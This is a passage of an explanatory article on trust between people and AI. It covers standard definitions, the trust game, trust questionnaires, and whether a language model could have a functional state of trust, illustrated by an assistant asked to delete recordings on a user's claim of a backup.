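# Trust as a functional concept: how it is measured between people and AI, and whether a learned system could have it

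## What trust means and the terms needed to study it

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do what matters to the one who trusts. Psychologists and economists have studied it between people for decades, and engineers have applied the idea to people and machines since the 1970s. Since 2024, researchers have also asked whether a language model, the kind of program behind today's AI assistants, trusts the people and sources it deals with, and whether anything inside it works the way trust works in a person. An internal state that responded to the same evidence as trust and produced the same behaviour would be a functional concept of trust, whether or not the machine felt anything.

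### The backup case

Suppose a user at a small film company asks an AI assistant to free up space on the company's server by deleting a folder of original recordings. The user says a backup exists on a drive at another site. The assistant has permission to delete files but can't access that drive to check. Deleting the originals does no harm if the backup exists, but if the user is lying or copied the wrong folder, the recordings will be lost for good.

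The assistant is the trustor here, the party that trusts or declines to, and the user is the trustee, the party being trusted. The vulnerability comes from the deletion, because the assistant cannot reverse it and the result depends on whether the user made the backup. The expectation is that the copy is where the user says it is. If the folder held only temporary files that the server rebuilds every night, a false claim about a backup would do no harm, so there would be no vulnerability and no need for trust.

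The company would bear most of the loss in this case. The assistant is vulnerable only in that its task would fail, and it is debatable whether that is enough.

### Two definitions

Most research on trust in machines starts from one of two definitions. The first comes from a paper about people at work, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as the willingness of one party, the trustor, to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor must be willing because they expect the other party to do a particular thing that matters to them, and must be willing whether or not they can monitor or control that party. The paper's main addition to earlier work was to mention vulnerability explicitly, which implies that the trustor has something important to lose.

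Their definition deliberately covers only cases where the trustee is an identifiable party whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition. A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but, by this definition, does not trust the weather. A strict reading could also rule out trust in an autopilot, and philosophers still dispute whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it.

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) wrote for engineers and dropped the requirement of volition. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or an automated system. Their definition doesn't mention monitoring or control, and it deliberately makes trust an attitude, whereas Mayer and colleagues make it a willingness. Lee and See borrow a chain from social psychology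 in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They place trust at the attitude stage. They argue that researchers who call the intention or the behaviour "trust" will confuse the effects of trust with those of workload or self-confidence, which also influence what people do.

In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) try to join the two. Their example is a driver who says she trusts her navigation system but stays on her usual road. They rename Lee and See's attitude "perceived trustworthiness". The driver weighs it against perceived risk, meaning what she expects to gain or lose by doing without the system, and then makes a yes-or-no decision to trust.

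The proposal differs from the 1995 model of Mayer and colleagues, in which trust exists before the trustor compares it with the risk of the situation, and the comparison determines only whether the trustor acts. They state that a person need not risk anything in order to trust. If the assistant in the backup case deletes a folder of rough drafts on the user's word but refuses to delete the originals, then under the 1995 model its trust may be the same both times, with a higher risk the second time. Under the model of Wisniewski and colleagues, it trusted the user the first time and distrusted the user the second time. An experimenter who varies the stakes will therefore describe the same results differently depending on the model.

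Many researchers do not state which definition of trust they are using. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (De Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles on trust between people and robots. Ten gave no definition of trust, and about as many used their own. Six used Lee and See's definition, and two used the one by Mayer and colleagues.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

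Mayer and colleagues reviewed 23 earlier accounts of why one person trusts another and reduced the qualities of the trustee listed in them to three. Some of those accounts had named only one quality, and one had named ten.

Ability is the trustee's competence in a particular domain. An analyst may be excellent at working with data but very bad at dealing with an important customer, so the question "Do you trust them?" needs to specify the task. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes the trustee wishes them well, apart from any profit motive. The standard example is a mentor who helps a junior colleague without reward. Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough, since few trustors would see integrity in a person who consistently seeks profit at any cost.

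The backup can fail through a lack of any of them:

- A user who lacks ability copies a folder of shortcuts, leaves the recordings behind, and honestly reports a backup.
- A user who lacks integrity never made the copy and claims to have done so.
- A user who lacks benevolence follows the rules to the letter, makes the copy that they require, and does not bother to mention that the drive is old and failing.

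In all of these cases the assistant receives much the same message.

Mayer and colleagues hold that the components can vary independently. They also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when a trustor can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as the two deal with each other directly. They do not settle whether some combinations lead to trust. For example, a manager may be devoted to one employee and unscrupulous with everyone else, which gives the employee reason both to trust the manager and to wonder how long the favour will last. Mayer and colleagues suggest that the employee's trust then depends largely on propensity, their term for a general readiness to trust people.

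They offered this model as a theory for others to test. Later evidence suggests that people separate the components less cleanly than the model does. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, gave human participants descriptions of a manager, a borrower, a babysitter and others, and varied their competence, benevolence and integrity. The participants' ratings of the three qualities were highly correlated, so a person rated as more competent was usually also rated as kinder and more honest.

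Benevolence and integrity are awkward to apply to a machine trustee, so Lee and See describe the basis of trust in automation in terms of its performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) treats performance as the counterpart of ability. In the backup case the trustee is a person, so ability, benevolence and integrity all apply as Mayer and colleagues meant them.

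### Telling trust from its neighbours

Trust is a property of the trustor and can differ from the trustee's trustworthiness. If two users send an AI assistant the same message saying they have made a backup, but only one has, an assistant with no other evidence will trust both equally and be wrong about one. Calibration is the match between people's trust in a system and its reliability, and Lee and See describe harmful failures of it. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to notice that an automated navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators made the opposite error and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

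Perceived trustworthiness is the trustor's estimate of the trustee's qualities, and it is distinct from both trustworthiness and trust. The estimate can be mistaken, and two people with the same estimate may trust to different degrees because they differ in their propensity to trust.

Reliance is the observable act of depending on another party's output or claim, whatever the attitude behind it. A person can rely without trusting. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) gives the example of an operator with a very high workload, who is likely to use an automated assistant even without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who does not trust a colleague but appears to, because she cooperates with him knowing that a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. They add that a lack of alternatives can have the same effect. A person can also trust without relying.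 Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

If the assistant in the backup case deletes the folder, it is relying on the user's claim. It might do so because it estimates that the user is probably right, or because its training makes it carry out every instruction. If training is the cause, it would have deleted the folder for a known liar too.

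Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from confidence, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Confidence is an expectation held without considering alternatives, as when most people leave the house unarmed each morning without thinking about it. Trust begins when a person sees that the other party might disappoint them and chooses to go ahead. By this standard, an assistant that processed the request without registering that the backup might not exist would show something closer to confidence than to trust.

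Predictability is an even weaker notion. A boss who always punishes people who bring him bad news is entirely predictable, which is why employees will not risk telling him the truth.

Distrust is harder to define, because researchers use the word in incompatible ways. In *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006) distinguish two camps. One, which they say includes Mayer and colleagues, treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale. The other treats them as separate dimensions, so a person can have a lot of both, or little of either, towards the same colleague. Lee and See define distrust as trust that falls short of what the automation can do, so under their definition it is always an error. Wisniewski and colleagues allow for appropriate distrust, where a person rightly decides not to use the system.

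Suppose the assistant refuses to delete the folder for two different users. The first is new, so the assistant knows nothing about them. The second claimed last week to have a backup that turned out not to exist. Trust is low in both cases, but only the second user has given the assistant a reason to expect a false claim. A single trust scale can give both users the same score, even though the assistant would need different evidence to change its decision about each.

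### Disposition, situation and experience

The level of trust also varies with the trustor, the occasion and the history between the parties. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, examined 101 papers containing 127 studies of people using automated systems and sorted the variation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. It adapts the concept of propensity from Mayer and colleagues, and *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* lists age, gender, culture and personality among the influences on it. Situational trust depends on the occasion, including the difficulty and risk of the task and the person's workload, mood, self-confidence and expertise. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* divides it into an initial part, formed before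 the person uses the system, and a dynamic part, formed during use. Hoff and Bashir built the scheme for human trustors, but it also fits the backup case fairly well. An assistant might accept unverified claims readily in general, do so less readily when a mistake is permanent, and adjust to how accurate this user's earlier claims turned out to be.

### The trust game

Economists' standard tool for observing trust in people's choices is what most later researchers call the trust game. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) called it an investment setting in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. The trustor starts with 10 units of money and decides how many to send to the trustee. The experimenter triples this amount. The trustee then decides how much to return, and the game ends.

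Suppose the trustor sends 5 of their 10. The trustee receives triple that, 15, and returns 6. The trustor finishes with 10 − 5 + 6 = 11, and the trustee with 15 − 6 = 9. Both have gained, since without the transfer they would have had 10 and 0. (In the original experiment the trustee also started with $10, and so would finish with $19.) A trustor who sends *s* and gets back *r* finishes with 10 − *s* + *r*, and so profits only if *r* is greater than *s*, which means the trustee must return more than a third of the tripled sum. Here the trustee returns 6 out of 15, or 40 per cent.

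The game contains each part of the definition. The trustor risks losing the amount sent, has an expectation about what the trustee will return, and cannot control that return. Berg and colleagues also removed the usual safeguards. The players were anonymous and played once, so they could not build a reputation, sign a contract or threaten punishment.

Under those conditions, pure self-interest implies that no money moves. A trustee who cares only about money loses one unit for every unit returned and gains nothing by it, so the trustee keeps everything, whatever the sum. A trustor who expects this will finish with 10 − *s*, which is highest when *s* is zero. Both assumptions are necessary, because a selfish trustor who expected a generous trustee would send money as an investment.

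In practice, most trustors sent money. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an entry in an online handbook of experimental economics, reports that 30 of the 32 trustors sent something. The average amount was $5.16, and five sent all $10. Of the 28 trustees who had been sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, while 11 or 12 returned more than the trustor had sent (*Reciprocal Motives* gives 11). On average, sending money left trustors about 50 cents worse off.

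Berg and colleagues then ran the game with new players who first read a summary of those results. These trustors sent $5.36 on average, an increase too small to be statistically significant. Trustees now returned enough that trustors gained $1.10 on average.

The amount sent still measures behaviour, and it has the same weakness as any measure of reliance. As *Reciprocal Motives* points out, a trustor may send money out of generosity, without expecting any back. Experimenters can check for this with a control game in which the second player cannot send anything back. Only the amount above what people give in the control game counts as evidence of trust.

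### Language models, activations and directions

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An AI assistant is a language model trained further to hold conversations, and it often has access to tools, such as a command that deletes files.

The network processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) examines GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. A token's activations at one layer can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property of the text, or of the model's behaviour, varies.

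One way to find a direction is to compare average activations. Debnath and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 100 one-line stories in which a software engineer shows a quality such as willingness to help a colleague, and 100 in which she shows the opposite. They ran both sets through a different model, GPT-J-6B, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted the second average from the first. The resulting vector points from unwillingness towards willingness, and a researcher can measure how far along it the activations for a new piece of text lie. In the backup case, a researcher would look for a direction that separates believable claims from doubtful ones, then measure the assistant's activations along it as the assistant processes the user's sentence about the drive. But the subtraction picks up every systematic difference between the two sets of stories, including tone. If the stories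 about trust are also more cheerful, the vector will partly track cheerfulness.

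## What would count as a functional concept of trust in a machine

The claim that a language model has a concept of trust can mean several things, and evidence for one of them can be very weak evidence for another. Suppose a vector in the model responded to stories about trust but not to stories that were merely cheerful. This would not show what the model uses the vector for. It might help the model follow a plot in which one colleague trusts another, yet have no effect on how the model treats its own users.

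### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The most modest claim is that the system represents trust between other people. When it reads about two people, its internal state depends on whether one trusts the other. Debnath and colleagues looked for such a representation in GPT-J-6B. They derived one trust vector from stories about whether an engineer, Katherine, trusts her colleague Alice, and another for trust in the opposite direction. Neither vector represents trust that GPT-J-6B itself might have in anyone.

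A stronger claim is that the system estimates how trustworthy someone is. Lerman and Dover gave their scenarios to five language models as well as to people, and the models reliably distinguished high competence, benevolence and integrity from low. In most scenarios the models also made more favourable decisions about people with more competence and integrity, such as granting larger loans or longer babysitting hours. But the models made these judgements because a prompt called for them, and a model can produce a judgement on request that has no influence on anything else it does.

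The strongest claim is that the system's own behavior depends on an internal state that works the way trust does in a person. Only this claim means that the system has a functional concept of trust.

In the backup case, suppose the user writes that Alice, the film's editor, trusts Bob, the technician who copied the folder, and so has not looked at the drive herself. The assistant could represent Alice's trust in Bob, correctly reporting it and predicting that she won't check his work tonight, without estimating his trustworthiness at copying files. Now suppose the user mentions that Bob's last two backups were empty. The assistant may rate Bob two out of ten if asked, but still delete the originals a moment later because its training makes it carry out every instruction. Its estimate of Bob's trustworthiness would then make no difference to its conduct.

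Conversely, a system could act on an estimate of a user's reliability without having a concept of trust. A short script could record whether each user's past statements about backups proved true, and require a file listing from anyone with a poor record, yet be unable to interpret the sentence "Alice trusts Bob". Similarly, a baby trusts its mother long before it can think about whether one person trusts another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, the philosopher Annette Baier thought that a theory of trust should not require concepts or abilities that a child could not have. If that is right, a model could trust without any rich representation of trust, and a researcher who finds such a representation has not yet shown that the model trusts.

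### Functional roles and the precedent of functional emotions

The functional role of a state is what it does in a system: which inputs cause it, how it combines with other states, and which outputs it causes. Describing this role doesn't specify what the state is made of. A thermostat with a bending metal strip and one with a chip have internal states with the same role, because in both, a low temperature produces a state that turns the heating on.

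For trust in the backup case, the inputs include the user's record, signs of competence, and details in the message. The state is a readiness to depend on this user for this kind of thing. The output is what the assistant does next, which may be to delete the folder on the user's word, ask for a file listing, move the folder to temporary storage, or refuse. The state also combines with others, such as an estimate of what the company would lose. The assistant's behavior alone isn't enough to identify a state with this role, since simple obedience can also lead it to delete the folder.

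Researchers at Anthropic took a similar approach to emotions in April 2026. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) defines functional emotions as patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion and that arise through the model's abstract representations of emotion concepts. A model that wrote "I'm delighted to help" as a stock phrase would meet the behavioural part of this definition but not the causal part. The paper reports both parts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers derived emotion vectors from the model's activations on short stories and found that adding the vectors changed what the model did. Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), calls the representations "functional"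 because they influence the model's behaviour in ways that matter.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that functional emotions do not imply that the model has any subjective experience, and that these emotions may work quite differently from human ones. They found no evidence that the Assistant, the character the model plays in conversation, has an emotional state that persists in the network's activity. The vectors respond to whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, such as a character's emotion when the model is writing a story. The model can still keep track of an earlier emotion by using the activations for earlier parts of the text. Sofroniew and colleagues do not treat emotions as a special class of concept, and they expect many of their findings to apply to other concepts.

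Trust needs a more demanding definition than emotions do, because it is always trust in someone and depends on how that party has behaved before. Calm, for example, doesn't have to be directed at anyone. Anthropic's definition of functional emotions doesn't require a state to be directed at another party or to depend on that party's past behavior.

### Five tests

The role of trust suggests five tests. In each, a researcher holds most of the backup case fixed, changes one thing, and observes the effect on the internal state or the assistant's behavior.

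The evidence test is whether relevant inputs move the state in the right direction. The user always claims that a backup exists, but in some runs she adds a file listing with matching sizes, and in others she mentions that the drive has been full since March. The state should rise with the file listing and fall with the full drive. It can pass the test even if it also responds to things that have no bearing on backups. Lerman and Dover found, for example, that some models consistently favoured older and male loan applicants. That kind of bias makes trust unfair and often mistaken, but it doesn't show that trust is absent, since stereotypes also influence whom people trust.

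Trust also has a target. Most philosophers treat it as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. You might trust a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. A test could put two users in one conversation and reveal that one of them lied about a backup. The state that governs how the assistant treats the other user should stay roughly the same. The researcher could then supply evidence that a user is careful with files but bad with budgets, and see whether the state differs between a request about files and a request about money. Some philosophers would not require this second result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Paul Faulkner, Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton resist the three-place analysis. An infant's trust in its mother involves no particular task, and hardly anyone would explain love or friendship as an attitude about a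 task. So a failure to distinguish between domains would count against a model on most theories but not all. A failure to distinguish between users would be more serious, and the finding that emotion vectors do not persistently follow any one character suggests that this failure is a real possibility for trust.

The distinctness test rules out states that usually accompany trust. To separate trust from liking, a researcher can compare a charming user who has a bad record with a rude user whose claims to have a backup have always been true. To separate it from agreement, the researcher can vary whether the assistant's own readings support the user's view that the server is full, while keeping the evidence about the backup the same. To separate it from general positivity, the researcher can use a cheerful message that admits the backup drive is blank.

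A bare estimate of probability is harder to rule out as trust. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), mentions Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Their confident prediction involved no trust in him.

The backup case can show the same contrast. Suppose the assistant puts the chance of a backup at 95 per cent in two versions. In one, its only evidence is the user's word, and in the other, its only evidence is the log of an automatic copying program. In both versions the backup turns out not to exist. If the user lied, the assistant now has reason to doubt her next statement, even one on a different subject, such as that the director has approved the deletion. If the program failed, the assistant has reason to doubt the program's other copies but no new reason to doubt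 the user. The probability assigned to "there is a backup" would fall by the same amount in both versions, so it would not show whether the assistant now has reason to doubt the user or the program.

The control test checks whether the state affects outputs. The researcher raises or lowers the state directly, leaves the user's message unchanged, and sees whether the assistant demands more or less proof. Without this test, the researcher can't rule out that the state has no effect on behavior, like the low rating of Bob that the obedient assistant gives and then ignores. The effect should also be selective. Changing the state should make little difference when the folder contains only temporary files, but a large difference when it contains the original recordings. If a higher value made the assistant comply more readily with every request, including requests where nobody's honesty matters,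 the state would be closer to obedience than to trust.

Finally, the updating test looks at whether the assistant changes how much it checks a user after relying on her and learning how things turned out. It should check her next request less if she restores a file from the drive a day later, and more if she writes that the drive was blank. The evidence test can use any clue about the user, but this test requires evidence of whether the user met an expectation that the assistant had acted on. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it would have to learn this through the text of the conversation or through notes it keeps between conversations.

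### Accounts that make trust a matter of belief

Philosophers and social scientists disagree about what trust is, which affects how much the five tests could prove. None of the accounts below was written with these tests in mind, so how each applies to them is an inference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* places Diego Gambetta among theorists for whom trust is an assessment of risk. On this view, we trust people when we rely on them because we see little risk in doing so, and their motives matter only insofar as they make the desired conduct likely. For Gambetta, passing the evidence, target and control tests together would probably be enough. A system that did so would estimate how risky it is to rely on this user for this task, and would act on that estimate. He would have no reason to require that trust differ from an estimate of probability, since he thinks such an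 estimate is most of what trust is. The usual criticism is that the theory cannot distinguish trust from mere reliance. The theory also implies that the short script with its record of past backups already trusts its users, or nearly does.

Russell Hardin's theory is more demanding. He describes a rational trustor as someone who roughly estimates whether the other party will be trustworthy and then "updates" that estimate as evidence arrives, which is almost the updating test. He also cares what the estimate is about. In his theory of encapsulated interest, trustworthy people want to maintain their relationship with the trustor, which gives them a reason to treat the trustor's interests as part of their own. Suppose two users have equally good records, but one is a freelancer who leaves for good tonight and the other is a staff editor who will need the assistant's help all year. On Hardin's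 view, the assistant has a reason to trust the editor that it lacks for the freelancer, so its state should reflect the difference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone can want to continue a relationship for the wrong reason. An employer might treat the women on his staff well only because he likes to have them around to fantasise about. He is reliable, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. Hardin's remark about updating can also establish only so much, because it describes rational trust. Many people keep trusting when they should have stopped, so a machine that failed to update might still trust, but badly.

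Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone developed their theory partly for artificial agents. As Debnath and colleagues summarise it, trust is a mental state that rests on beliefs about the trustee's competence, willingness and predictability, and also involves the trustor's goals, plans and social setting. In the backup case, the assistant's goal is to free up space without losing anything the company needs. To trust the user, it would have to believe that she knows how to copy the folder, was willing to do so, and generally does what she says.

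Castelfranchi and Falcone could accept most of the five tests, but their theory would also require the state to have parts that a researcher can vary separately. A single number would not be enough, even if it passed every test. If the assistant doubts the user's competence, it should offer instructions or ask her to open one of the copied files. If it doubts her willingness, instructions won't help, and it needs evidence from someone else. An assistant that reacted the same way to both doubts would have an overall score for the user but not the separate beliefs about competence and willingness that the theory describes.

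### Accounts that require more than belief

Baier argues that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's good will. If someone has poisoned food on the shelves of a local shop, customers may have to keep buying there. They can rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, but they no longer trust as they did. Someone who trusts accepts that another person could harm them through ill will or lack of good will, but doesn't expect it. If that trust fails, they are betrayed or at least let down, whereas someone who merely relied on another is only disappointed.

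An assistant could pass all five tests while depending entirely on its users' fear of dismissal, so Baier would not accept them as sufficient and would add a test of motive. Two users might be equally likely to have made the backup, one because the company fines people who lose footage and the other because she cares about her colleagues' work. Only the second would be a candidate for trust. The assistant should also respond differently if the recordings are gone because a user lied than if an honest mistake did equal harm.

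These additions do not obviously require consciousness. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) says she never meant that trust must begin with a voluntary act or that the truster must think about possible betrayal. Mayer and colleagues, by contrast, would call such an unreflective attitude confidence rather than trust. An assistant that never registered the risk of a missing backup is therefore more likely to count as trusting on Baier's account than on theirs, provided it relies on something like good will.

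Katherine Hawley's account of trust keeps the possibility of betrayal but doesn't require a particular motive. In her example, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work and you eat the leftovers. You rely on this but have no right to feel betrayed if one day there is nothing left, because the colleague never made a commitment. Hawley holds that to trust someone is to believe that they have a commitment to do something and to rely on them to meet it. In the backup case, her account distinguishes a user who promised to make a copy from one who copies everything out of habit, even if a backup is equally likely in both cases. A researcher could look for that difference in a model without asking whether the model feels anything, which makes Hawley's account the easiest of the normative ones to test. However, there are counterexamples, such as Andrew Kirton's case, cited in the Stanford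 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of an enlisted sailor struggling in the water after his ship sank. He trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, and felt betrayed when they followed it.

In the 1990s, Karen Jones described trust as optimism about another person's good will and competence, together with the expectation that knowing we are counting on them will move them. This optimism is an attitude similar to a feeling, and we can have it without believing that the person will come through. It affects how the trustor handles evidence. Jones writes that it "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another", in a passage quoted in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

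This suggests a further experiment for the backup case. The assistant tries to contact the remote drive and gets no answer. The drive could be unplugged, or the user could have invented it. If the state is trust in Jones's sense, raising it should push the assistant towards the innocent explanation. Jones would accept the control test and the separation from probability, but would expect the state to pass the evidence and updating tests only imperfectly. Jones (2012), in *Response to Nancy Daukas*, describes trust in one's own intellect as optimism about one's competence in a particular domain, and notes that this trust adjusts slowly when people change their minds about how reliable they are in that domain. Jones concedes that slow response alone does not prove that trust is more than belief, because it could have another explanation.

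Lerman and Dover found that competence, benevolence and integrity accounted for much more of the variation in the models' decisions than in people's. Hardin could see this as a sign of an orderly estimate, but for Jones, a trustor that always adjusted its trust exactly as far as the evidence warranted would lack something typical of trust.

Jones later gave up the theory based on good will because a narrow reading of "good will" excludes too much and a broad one is too uninformative. In the later theory, being trustworthy means responding to the fact that someone is counting on you. An assistant could invite that response by telling the user, "I can't see the drive, so I'm going to delete these on your word." It has the kind of expectation the theory requires if it expects the user to double-check because of this warning, but not if it gives the warning only as a formality.

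Faulkner's solution is to distinguish two kinds of trust. Predictive trust is relying on someone and believing they will do what you need. If they don't, you are merely disappointed. Affective trust adds the expectation that they ought to do it because you depend on them, and that they will do it for that reason. The five tests could provide good evidence of predictive trust in a machine, but they would need the additions from Baier, Hawley and Jones to provide much evidence of affective trust.

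### The objection that a machine has nothing to lose

Trust requires vulnerability, and a machine appears to have none. If the recordings disappear, the assistant goes on to the next request. One could conclude that the assistant risks other people's property and does not trust anyone.

A defender can reply that the assistant has goals, and that the user's false claim would defeat one of them. This fits Castelfranchi and Falcone, who tie trust to goals. But having a goal that someone can defeat isn't enough to make a system vulnerable in the relevant sense, because a thermostat would then be vulnerable to anyone who leaves a window open. The assistant may differ because, unlike the thermostat, it adjusts its precautions to the possible loss. If it deletes temporary files at once but holds the recordings for a week until someone has checked the drive, it is treating their survival as something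 to protect.

The defender can also point to the interests of users, since people often trust on someone else's behalf. In another of Hawley's examples, you trust your daughter's friend to keep a promise to take her home from a party, and your daughter is the one who would be stranded if the friend broke it. The assistant likewise relies on the user's word about recordings that belong to the company. The parallel is incomplete, since a parent cares what happens to the daughter, and for Baier we value the things we put at risk when we trust. Nobody has shown that an assistant values the recordings in any sense beyond acting to protect them.

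The objection is therefore strong against the claim that a machine trusts in Baier's sense. It is much weaker against the functional claim, which needs only a state whose effect on conduct grows with how much someone stands to lose. Because of this objection, a researcher who gives a model imaginary money in a trust game should first check that the amount at stake affects its choices. If it doesn't, the game involves no vulnerability, even in the functional sense.

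### The objection that a model only emulates trust

Lerman and Dover use "emulated trust" to mean the trust that one can infer from a model's output. They chose a cautious term because a model might reach the same judgement as a person in a different way, for instance by consistently mapping words like "honest" to high scores. A sceptic can go further and say that the model only imitates trust.

If the sceptic means that the model only reproduces the kind of sentence that trusting people write, the distinctness and control tests can be used to check whether this is true of a particular model. Lerman and Dover's experiments could not, because they varied the descriptions and recorded the answers without examining the model's internals.

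The sceptic may mean instead that the model is acting. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's novel, and Anthropic also compares the model to a method actor. A novelist can write a gullible character without being gullible, so any trust might belong to the character alone. But an assistant that plays a trusting character deletes real files, and the film company's loss is the same whether the trust belonged to the model or the character.

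A model can play several characters, as an actor does, and the same vector can serve for more than one of them. In one of Anthropic's experiments, the vector for desperation became active while Claude read an executive's desperate emails, and later while Claude worked out its own response. A trust vector could likewise be active because Alice trusts Bob in an email, or because the assistant is about to act on Bob's word. To tell these apart, a researcher needs cases where the two explanations predict different activity, such as an email in which Alice plainly trusts Bob, with an attachment that proves he lied to her. The researcher could also instruct the model to play a suspicious auditor. If it then treated the same user completely differently, any trust it had shown before depended on the role.

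The remaining possibility is that "only emulates" means "feels nothing". How much this matters depends on the account of trust. For Gambetta and Hardin, a system that makes the right estimates and acts on them has done everything that trusting involves, so emulating trust would be trusting, just as a program that emulates a pocket calculator really does add. Holton believes that trusting someone includes a readiness to feel betrayed. If he is right, a machine that passed all five tests might still not have trust.

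## Measuring people's trust in a system with questionnaires

The usual way to measure people's trust in a system is to ask them about it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89 per cent of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. Questionnaires suit Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, because a person can have an attitude without acting on it. They are an explicit measure, which means that people report their own trust, in this case by rating a series of statements or questions called items.

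In this research the trustee is a machine, so the trustors in the backup case are now the film company's staff. Suppose the company is considering letting its AI assistant manage the server unsupervised and wants to know how much the staff trust the assistant. Someone has to choose a scale, decide what its items refer to and when people should answer them, turn the answers into scores, and check that the scores measure trust.

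### Choosing a scale

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used scale in 2000. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) describes how Jian and colleagues took words linked to trust in machines and used cluster analysis, a statistical method, to group similar ones. This produced one group about trust and another about distrust, from which they drew seven positive statements, such as "The system is dependable", and five negative ones, such as "The system is deceptive". People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Some researchers call these 12 items the Trust in Automation Scale and others call them the Trust between People and Automation scale. The name "the Jian scale" avoids confusion with the next scale.

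Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire has 19 items and was originally in German. A 2021 review, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, lists separate subscales for the system's reliability and competence, the user's understanding of it, familiarity with it, the intentions of its developers, and trust itself. This separation is useful because some questionnaires measure the qualities that make a system seem trustworthy and call the result trust, as Scharowski and colleagues point out. With Körber's scale, a company could learn that its staff think an AI assistant is competent but distrust the firm that sells it.

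The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle developed for robots, is closer to the model of ability, benevolence and integrity. People rate how well words such as "capable", "reliable", "sincere" and "ethical" describe the robot, and they can answer "does not fit" if a word makes no sense for it. Without that option, someone who gave a file manager a low score for sincerity might only mean that software can't be sincere.

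In Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale for human-robot interaction, people give percentages, such as how much of the time the robot will be reliable. A researcher can compare an answer of 80 per cent with the robot's record. But the answer is an estimate of trustworthiness, and a person could believe that an AI assistant works 99 per cent of the time and still not give it access to original recordings.

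Because all of these questionnaires take time to fill in, McGrath and colleagues cut the Jian scale down to three items, called the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS): "I am confident in the system", "I can trust the system" and "The system is reliable". Using answers from 540 people, they chose items that correlated strongly with the rest of the scale and with people's intention to use the AI. Selecting on intention makes it more likely that later tests will find that the short scale predicts intention. The selection also removed every negative item and the only item about integrity. A short scale can still measure distrust. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* presents a four-item version of a scale for medical advice, with two items on trust and two on distrust.

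| Scale | Items and answers | Dimensions | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | 12 statements, rated 1 to 7 | One in the original paper, two in later analyses | Researchers disagree on how to score it; the item on familiarity fits poorly with the rest |
| Körber's Trust in Automation | 19 statements | Several, including reliability, understanding, familiarity, developers' intentions and trust | Studies often use only some subscales, so their totals differ in content |
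| S-TIAS | 3 statements, rated 1 to 7 | One | No items on integrity or distrust |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | 16 words in the original version, rated 0 to 7 or "does not fit" | Reliable, capable, sincere, ethical | Moral words may suit simple software badly, and "does not fit" leaves gaps in the data |
| Trust Perception Scale | 40 items, or 14 in the short form, answered in percentages | One overall percentage | Some items suit robots with bodies better than software; asks about the robot's qualities more than the trustor's willingness |

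### Naming the trustee

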